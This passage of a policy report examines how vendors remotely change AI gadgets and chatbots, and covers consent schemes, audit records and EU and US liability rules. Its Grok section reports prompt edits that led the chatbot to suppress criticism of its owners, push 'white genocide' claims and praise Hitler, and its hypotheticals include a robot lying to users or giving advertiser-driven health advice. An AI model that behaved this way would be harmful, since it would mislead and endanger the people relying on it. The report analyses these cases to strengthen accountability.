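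If Ana later bought a separate monthly subscription, such as one for a longer memory, Article 19 would give her a right to advance notice and a free exit for that subscription, but not for the robot itself. She would still have some protection for the robot, because a change that takes away qualities she could reasonably expect may count as a defect. Under the EU's older directive on unfair contract terms, a clause that lets a seller alter a product without a valid reason may also be unfair. But she would have to complain after the change had been made. A right to leave is also less useful to someone who has bought a machine, since ending the service leaves her with a robot that can't talk.

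### A consent scheme for Ana's robot

A better scheme would sort all changes to the product by their effect on the owner, whether the changes happen in the robot or on a server. The periods in the table are suggestions.

| Change | What Ana gets first | What she can choose | If she doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security fix | A short notice, or none if the flaw is urgent | Postpone it for two weeks, or refuse it and use the robot offline | The fix installs |
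| Behaviour change | A plain description with sample answers from before and after | Accept it, or keep the old behaviour for at least six months | The old behaviour stays for those six months |
| Loss of function | Ninety days' notice and the reason | Keep the function offline if possible, or return the robot for a partial refund | The function ends on the date given, and she can still claim the refund |

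Suppose that in March the vendor plans three changes to Ana's robot. The first fixes a security hole that let strangers on the same Wi-Fi forge the reply to the robot's start-up message, and it installs overnight. The second would switch the robot to a cheaper chat model. Ana gets a message with the old and new models' answers to the same few questions, and the old model stays until she decides or six months have passed. The third would end voice calls in June. Ana bought the robot partly to call her sister, so she sends it back.

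The vendor can't ask the owner about every adjustment, or she would get 25 notices a month again. It could list small behaviour changes in a monthly summary and ask for her agreement only when a change affects the robot's character, voice or memories, its advice on health or money, or what it records and sends. The vendor should get her explicit yes before the robot makes paid recommendations, and should never treat silence as agreement, however much time passes.

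Some changes can't wait for the owner's answer. Energize Lab suspended its robots' long-term memory because strangers could access it, and giving ninety days' notice would have left the data exposed for that long. In such a case, the vendor should act at once, tell owners the same day, and refund those who paid if the function doesn't return by a stated date. The same exception covers Meta's camera update, because delay would have harmed the people being filmed, but Meta should then give owners a way to challenge a mistaken shut-off.

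Vendors will be tempted to label other changes as security fixes. A rule could counter this by requiring a mixed update to meet the strictest requirement that applies to any part of it, which would give vendors a reason to keep fixes separate. The robot can enforce part of this rule itself if changes to its most sensitive software need a signature from Ana's phone. For changes on the server, she depends on the vendor's public log and on people who check it.

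Under this scheme, Google would have had to ask before Chrome stored the model, and iLife would have had to explain before the sale that the vacuum needed to report to the company's servers, if that was the case.

### When the user is a child

A parent usually buys a talking toy bear and a child usually talks to it, so the person who can legally agree to a change is usually not the one most likely to notice it. Meta's terms let a parent create an account for a child aged 10 to 12, although these accounts may not work on its wearable products. The parent is responsible for what the child does with the account and for making sure the child understands the terms, though few ten-year-olds could understand them. Within 30 days of turning 13, the child must take over the account or lose access to the device.

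European data protection law similarly requires a parent's consent when an online service relies on consent to process the data of a child under 16, or under a lower age set by national law, which can't be below 13. This rule covers the data the bear collects but not a change to its personality.

A parent's agreement should not be enough to allow every change to a child's device. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires companies that run companion chatbots to find out users' ages or protect all users as if they were children. According to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), companies that admit children must also set protective defaults and offer parental controls, and may not show children advertising based on their activity elsewhere. A vendor of talking bears should likewise leave out paid recommendations, even if a parent has agreed to them.

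For other behaviour changes, the parent should decide, and the child should first be told about the change in words she understands. A six-year-old can't judge a new language model, but she can tell her mother that the bear sounds wrong, and a mother who has had the notice will know why. If the child objects to a new voice or character, the parent can keep the old one for the six months the scheme allows. Security fixes and stricter safety filters should go ahead without waiting for either of them. A teenager should get the notices herself, and her parents should not be able to rewrite her companion's personality without her knowledge.

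## Who answers for a remote change that does harm?

An owner harmed by a change she never agreed to has to find out who made it before she can hold anyone responsible. Three incidents in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, show how hard that is, even with a very public product. According to Chauvin and colleagues, people on X got a Grok with a modified system prompt in all three, and xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

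### Three changes to Grok

In February 2025 users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that a recent hire from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone and that the company had removed it. He also defended letting anyone see the prompt, which is how users had found the instruction.

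At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt that xAI's chatbot Grok uses to answer posts on X, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that the edit had bypassed its review process and broken its policies. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not name the person or publish the wording of the edit.

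For about 16 hours on 7 and 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that ran before the language model. The update had restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The company removed the code and published the new prompt.

All three explanations may be true, but outsiders could not test them. An edit would have looked the same on X whether it came from an employee disobeying instructions, an employee following them or an intruder with an employee's password. Blaming a new hire also draws attention away from the controls that allowed the edit, and the May incident suggests that xAI had still not fixed those controls three months later.

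The May promise did some good. By July anyone could read a recent instruction in the GitHub files for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and could see xAI delete it during the incident. But the files are copies that xAI uploads, and outsiders can't confirm what is in use, as Abraham and Bucknall found with every developer they scored. Log-probability tracking would not have helped either, because it tests the programming interface and the altered prompts were on X.

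### What a record of changes must contain

xAI could have settled most of these doubts with a good record of each change, shown to someone independent. The table lists what such a record needs, with invented entries for the lozenge line in Ana's robot.

| Entry | What an investigator can learn from it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Whether the change was live when the harm happened | From 3 March 2027, 02:14, to 19 March, 09:30 |
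| Person | Who made the edit, and with which login | Employee 417, personal login |
| Authority | Who approved it, and for what reason | Head of marketing, advertising contract |
| Layer changed | Which part to examine | System prompt |
| Hashes before and after | Which exact versions ran | Two hashes, each matching a stored copy |
| Devices affected | Whether the change reached the victim | All English-speaking robots, 31,200 in total |
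| Notice given | What owners could have known | None |
| Keeper | Who could have altered or lost the record | The vendor and an outside laboratory |

A record of who made a change is of limited use if it doesn't also show who approved it. If it shows only that employee 417 made the edit, the vendor can say he acted without permission, and he can say his manager told him to do it. The name also doesn't identify who made the change if staff share a login, as everyone with Yarbo's root password did. The hashes are of little use unless someone has kept copies of the versions.

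Edits to a robot's memory of a household need their own record, because a change to one family's notes would never appear in a list of product updates. Ana should be able to read hers and see that someone at the vendor added a note about her doctor on a day when she hadn't spoken to the robot.

The vendor should not be the only one keeping the record of changes, even if outsiders can detect deletions from its log, because it can still decide what to enter. The record also has to last, because under the product liability rules described below, an injured person can generally sue until ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 if the injury takes a long time to appear. A vendor that deletes its records after two years may destroy evidence that a customer will need in year eight.

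Public change logs cannot currently fill this role. Of the nine developers Abraham and Bucknall examined, eight publish release notes, but only two flag safety-relevant changes, and none links its content policy to a particular model version.

### Five starting dates in European law

Three EU laws bear on harmful remote changes, and most of their duties have not yet begun.

| Date | What starts |
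|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products first sold in the EU from that day |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products |

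The product liability rules matter most to an injured owner because they are the only ones of the three designed to compensate her. Under the 1985 directive they replace, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. A vendor that adds a lozenge line two years after selling a robot would therefore have a strong defence.

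The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets a manufacturer defend itself by proving that its product was safe when it left the factory. The defence doesn't apply where the defect comes from software, an update, a connected digital service or the lack of a necessary safety update, provided that this was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises a change, or if it is able to supply updates. A vendor that can still change the robot therefore can't use the defence for these defects.

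As first published, the new directive applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old one to products placed there before that date, so neither would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 changed the new directive's wording to "after 8 December". Member states must have national laws implementing it in place by 9 December.

Ana's robot went on sale before the rules changed, so the old rules still apply to it. She might argue that an update sent in 2027 is itself a new product, since the new directive counts software as a product, but no court has yet had to decide this.

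The new rules also help with attribution. If a claimant presents enough facts to make her case plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The vendor can't limit its liability to her through its terms of service. If the vendor is based outside the EU, as Energize Lab and Yarbo are, she can claim from the importer or the vendor's authorised representative or, if there is neither, from the company that handled warehousing and delivery.

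However, these rules cover only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal files. They exclude damage to the defective product itself, so the owner of a vacuum that its maker remotely disables gets nothing under them. Hollister would also get nothing for hearing that his parents had died, unless a doctor found that it had made him ill.

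### Who has to report a break-in

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does not compensate victims, but it requires vendors to disclose some of what victims need to know. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties have begun, and Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) notes that they also cover products already on the market.

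A manufacturer must report exploited flaws and severe incidents to the national security response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. An exploited flaw is one that a malicious person has demonstrably used without the system owner's permission. Severe incidents include those that could put malicious code on the product. The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the fuller notice of an incident. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and the authorities may tell them if the manufacturer is slow to do so.

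Azdoufal's experiment on Hollister's toy would not count as malicious exploitation, since he meant no harm and Hollister had agreed. But intruders put malicious software on a server that Energize Lab used. If the company sells robots in the EU and learned of the break-in after 11 September, it probably had 24 hours to report it. Small firms have the same duty to report but face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

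These duties would not cover a lozenge line that the vendor added on purpose, because nobody broke in. If an employee added the same line against orders, it might count as a severe incident, since the company has to state in its first warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act.

The Act comes closest to requiring an audit record in its technical rules, which apply from December 2027. Products will have to record relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to data or functions, and let the user opt out of this recording. The rules also cover a vendor's server software if the vendor designed it or took responsibility for its design. They may not cover a chat model rented from another company, or changes to that model.

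### When a change needs a new assessment

Both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act use the term "substantial modification" for a change that can require a new assessment of the product. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the change must affect compliance with the security requirements or alter the product's intended purpose. A security patch or a new interface language normally doesn't qualify. A new feature may qualify, even if it comes in the same update as a security fix, because it can give attackers another way in.

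Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of a system that moves from supporting a person's decision to making it. Periodic retraining doesn't count if the provider set its limits in advance, had them assessed and documented them.

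The new assessment applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary talking robot is probably not one. It might become one if it infers its owner's mood from her voice, because emotion recognition is on the list of high-risk uses. An update that added mood detection could therefore have much greater legal consequences than one that replaced the whole chat model.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also clarified that a vendor that lawfully sells even one unit before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The regulation also moved machinery, which would include many robot mowers, out of the AI Act's main regime. Equivalent rules for AI that performs a safety function in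 machines should apply through machinery law by August 2028.

An awkward side effect of this grace period is that a vendor avoids the duties by leaving a poor design alone but takes them on by redesigning it for the better. But the grace period also gives vendors a reason to consider carefully before transforming a product that people already own.

### Rules designed for remote change

Cars and medical devices have had rules of this kind for longer. United Nations Regulation 156, from 2020, covers software updates for vehicles, and the EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. A carmaker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its process for managing updates. For software that affects functions the authorities have approved, it must keep a register of the versions before and after each update, with data for checking that nobody has altered them. It must also document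 the purpose of each update and which vehicles will receive it.

If the update would affect an approved function, the carmaker must go back to the authorities first. Drivers must be told beforehand what the update is for, what it will change, how long it will take and what won't work in the meantime. Afterwards, they must be told whether it succeeded. If an update fails, the car must return to the earlier version or a safe state.

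If such a rule had applied to Ana's vendor, it would already have had most of the entries in the audit record. But the register doesn't have to name the employee who made a change, and the carmaker keeps it and shows it to the authorities on request. So it would be good evidence about a faulty update but weaker evidence in a dispute over who secretly ordered an update. The United States does not apply the regulation, so drivers there can't count on any of this.

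The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for planned changes in advance. Ferrario and Hatherley trace this to a proposal that paired a list of expected changes with a method for carrying them out safely. Congress put such plans, called "predetermined change control plans", into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-based devices two years later. A plan describes each intended change, how the maker will test it and its risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

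Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. Under that plan, the company can't release a version that finds 93%. It also needs a separate application for a version that looks for tumours as well, however well that version performs.

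Something similar could work for Ana's robot. The vendor could write a plan that lets it replace the chat model if the new one passes a test on health questions, including questions from people with allergies. The plan would not include paid recommendations, so adding them would be a breach even if nobody was hurt. The full FDA process would be far too expensive for a toy, but a vendor could publish such a plan without a regulator, and customers could hold the vendor to it.

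### What the American audits may cover

Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so it is still unclear whether auditors will have to examine changes made after release.

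If those standards cover only the testing of new models, an auditor could approve a company whose staff can rewrite a live prompt in the middle of the night. If they also cover access to prompts, filters and routing rules, the auditor could check for the kind of failure that occurred at xAI in May 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and apart from Meta, which sells glasses, the six companies mainly supply the makers of talking gadgets. Even a thorough audit of OpenAI would not cover the memory database of a toy company that pays to use its model.

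### Why permission makes the difference

An intruder who plants a false note in Ana's robot commits a crime in most countries, but the vendor probably does not break computer misuse laws by planting the same note, because those laws punish acts done without permission. An EU directive of 2013 requires member states to criminalise serious cases of intentionally altering computer data "without right", which essentially means without authorisation from the owner or another rights holder. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who knowingly sends a program or command and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation.

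The vendor owns or rents its server and needs nobody else's permission to edit a file there. The robot belongs to Ana, but she gave the vendor permission to update it when she accepted the terms of service. A clause like Meta's, which reserves the right to change any feature, can therefore give the vendor a contractual right to make a change that would be an offence if a stranger made it.

The protection that terms of service give a vendor has limits. Permission to install updates does not obviously include permission to do damage with them. In 2020 Apple agreed to pay at least $310 million to settle US lawsuits over updates that had slowed older iPhones. The claims included computer misuse, and Apple admitted no wrongdoing. Terms of service can't remove a vendor's liability under the new European product rules, and they don't bind a child or a guest who never accepted them.

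Employees are harder to prosecute for unauthorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. An employee with a valid login for the prompt could make the same argument. Prosecutors might still rely on the rule against causing damage without authorisation, which is about what the employee did with his access.

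Security researchers can face the opposite problem. Hollister could give Azdoufal permission to experiment on his toy, but not on the server where Azdoufal made the changes. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has advised its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind other countries or stop a company from suing. If the legal risk deters researchers, owners lose the help of the people most likely to discover who changed their devices.

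### One asthma attack

Suppose Ana replaces her robot with one first sold in the EU in January 2027. She has asthma that aspirin and similar painkillers can trigger, and the robot has this on record. In March she asks the robot about a sore throat, and it recommends a brand of lozenge that contains flurbiprofen, a painkiller that people with her condition should avoid. She takes one and spends two nights in hospital.

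| Who made the change | What happened | Whom she can probably claim from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Added the lozenge line for an advertiser | The vendor | Whether bad advice is a product defect |
| Employee | Added the same line secretly, for a bribe | The vendor, and the employee under national law | Whether the prompt was still within the vendor's control |
| Model supplier | Replaced the model, and the new one overlooked the note about her asthma | The vendor and the supplier | Proving that the replacement caused the answer |
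| Intruder | Deleted the note and invented a doctor's recommendation | The vendor if its security was defective, and the intruder if anyone can find him | Showing that the security was defective |

The difficulty with advice arises in all four cases. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the advice and not in the printed paper. The new directive's introduction also states that information is not a product.

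A robot's vendor is in a weaker position than the newspaper. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points out that the same introduction treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, and Ana can argue that software that fails to use a stored warning about her asthma has malfunctioned. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida drew a similar line, allowing a mother to bring product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI after her son's suicide, as far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. The case later settled. Ana's argument is good but untested, and a vendor's lawyers would certainly cite the newspaper case.

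The vendor might also blame Ana for not reading the leaflet, and a court can reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault. The vendor's argument is weaker if the robot told her it had taken her asthma into account.

If an employee added the line, the vendor will deny authorising it. That may not matter, because the vendor could still supply updates, which is enough for control. Many countries also make employers answer for what their staff do at work, though a court might decide that taking a bribe falls outside the job. Ana's claim would be stronger if records showed that the vendor let one person change the prompt without approval, and weaker if they showed that the employee forged a colleague's approval, though the forgery probably wouldn't defeat it.

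If the supplier replaced the model, Ana can claim the full amount from either the vendor or the supplier. The supplier avoids liability if it proves that the fault lay in the robot's design or in the vendor's instructions, for example because the vendor used a general chat model for health advice without extra checks. If the vendor pays, it can try to recover the money from the supplier, unless the supplier is a small software company and the vendor waived that right in their contract. If the model is free, open-source software that nobody supplied commercially, its developer is exempt and the vendor has to pay.

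An intruder's involvement doesn't reduce the vendor's liability if a defect in the product also contributed to the harm. A vendor whose server, like Energize Lab's, never checked who was connecting would struggle to avoid liability. A vendor has a defence if it followed the security rules and the intruder used a flaw that nobody could have discovered. Ana could then claim only against the intruder, who may be impossible to find or have no money.

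### Where no one is clearly liable

A vendor that keeps no records could benefit from its own neglect. A court can order it to disclose only the evidence it has, so the presumption against companies that withhold evidence may not apply. Ana could rely on another rule, under which the court presumes a defect or its link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. That helps, but a duty on the vendor to keep records would help her more.

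Government orders leave another gap, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that results from complying with legal requirements. If a government ordered a vendor to alter a robot's filters, and the alteration removed a warning that Ana needed, the vendor would probably use this defence. It is an open question whether the defence covers a secret order aimed at one household, as opposed to a published rule for everybody. Ana could try to sue the government if she learned about the order.

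The directive also doesn't require vendors to carry insurance. EU countries may set up compensation schemes for people whose claims fail because no one is liable or the company is insolvent, but they don't have to. This matters for gadgets from small companies, which may go out of business long before the ten years are over.

Some harms from remote changes also do not legally count as injuries. A robot can lie to a lonely person about her family, turn a child against people with green hair, or lose the personality its owner loved, and product liability law offers no compensation unless a doctor diagnoses a condition. European data protection law can compensate people for distress if the vendor mishandled their personal data, which might cover a false note in a robot's memory. It would not help a family whose robot became cruel because the vendor switched to a cheaper model.
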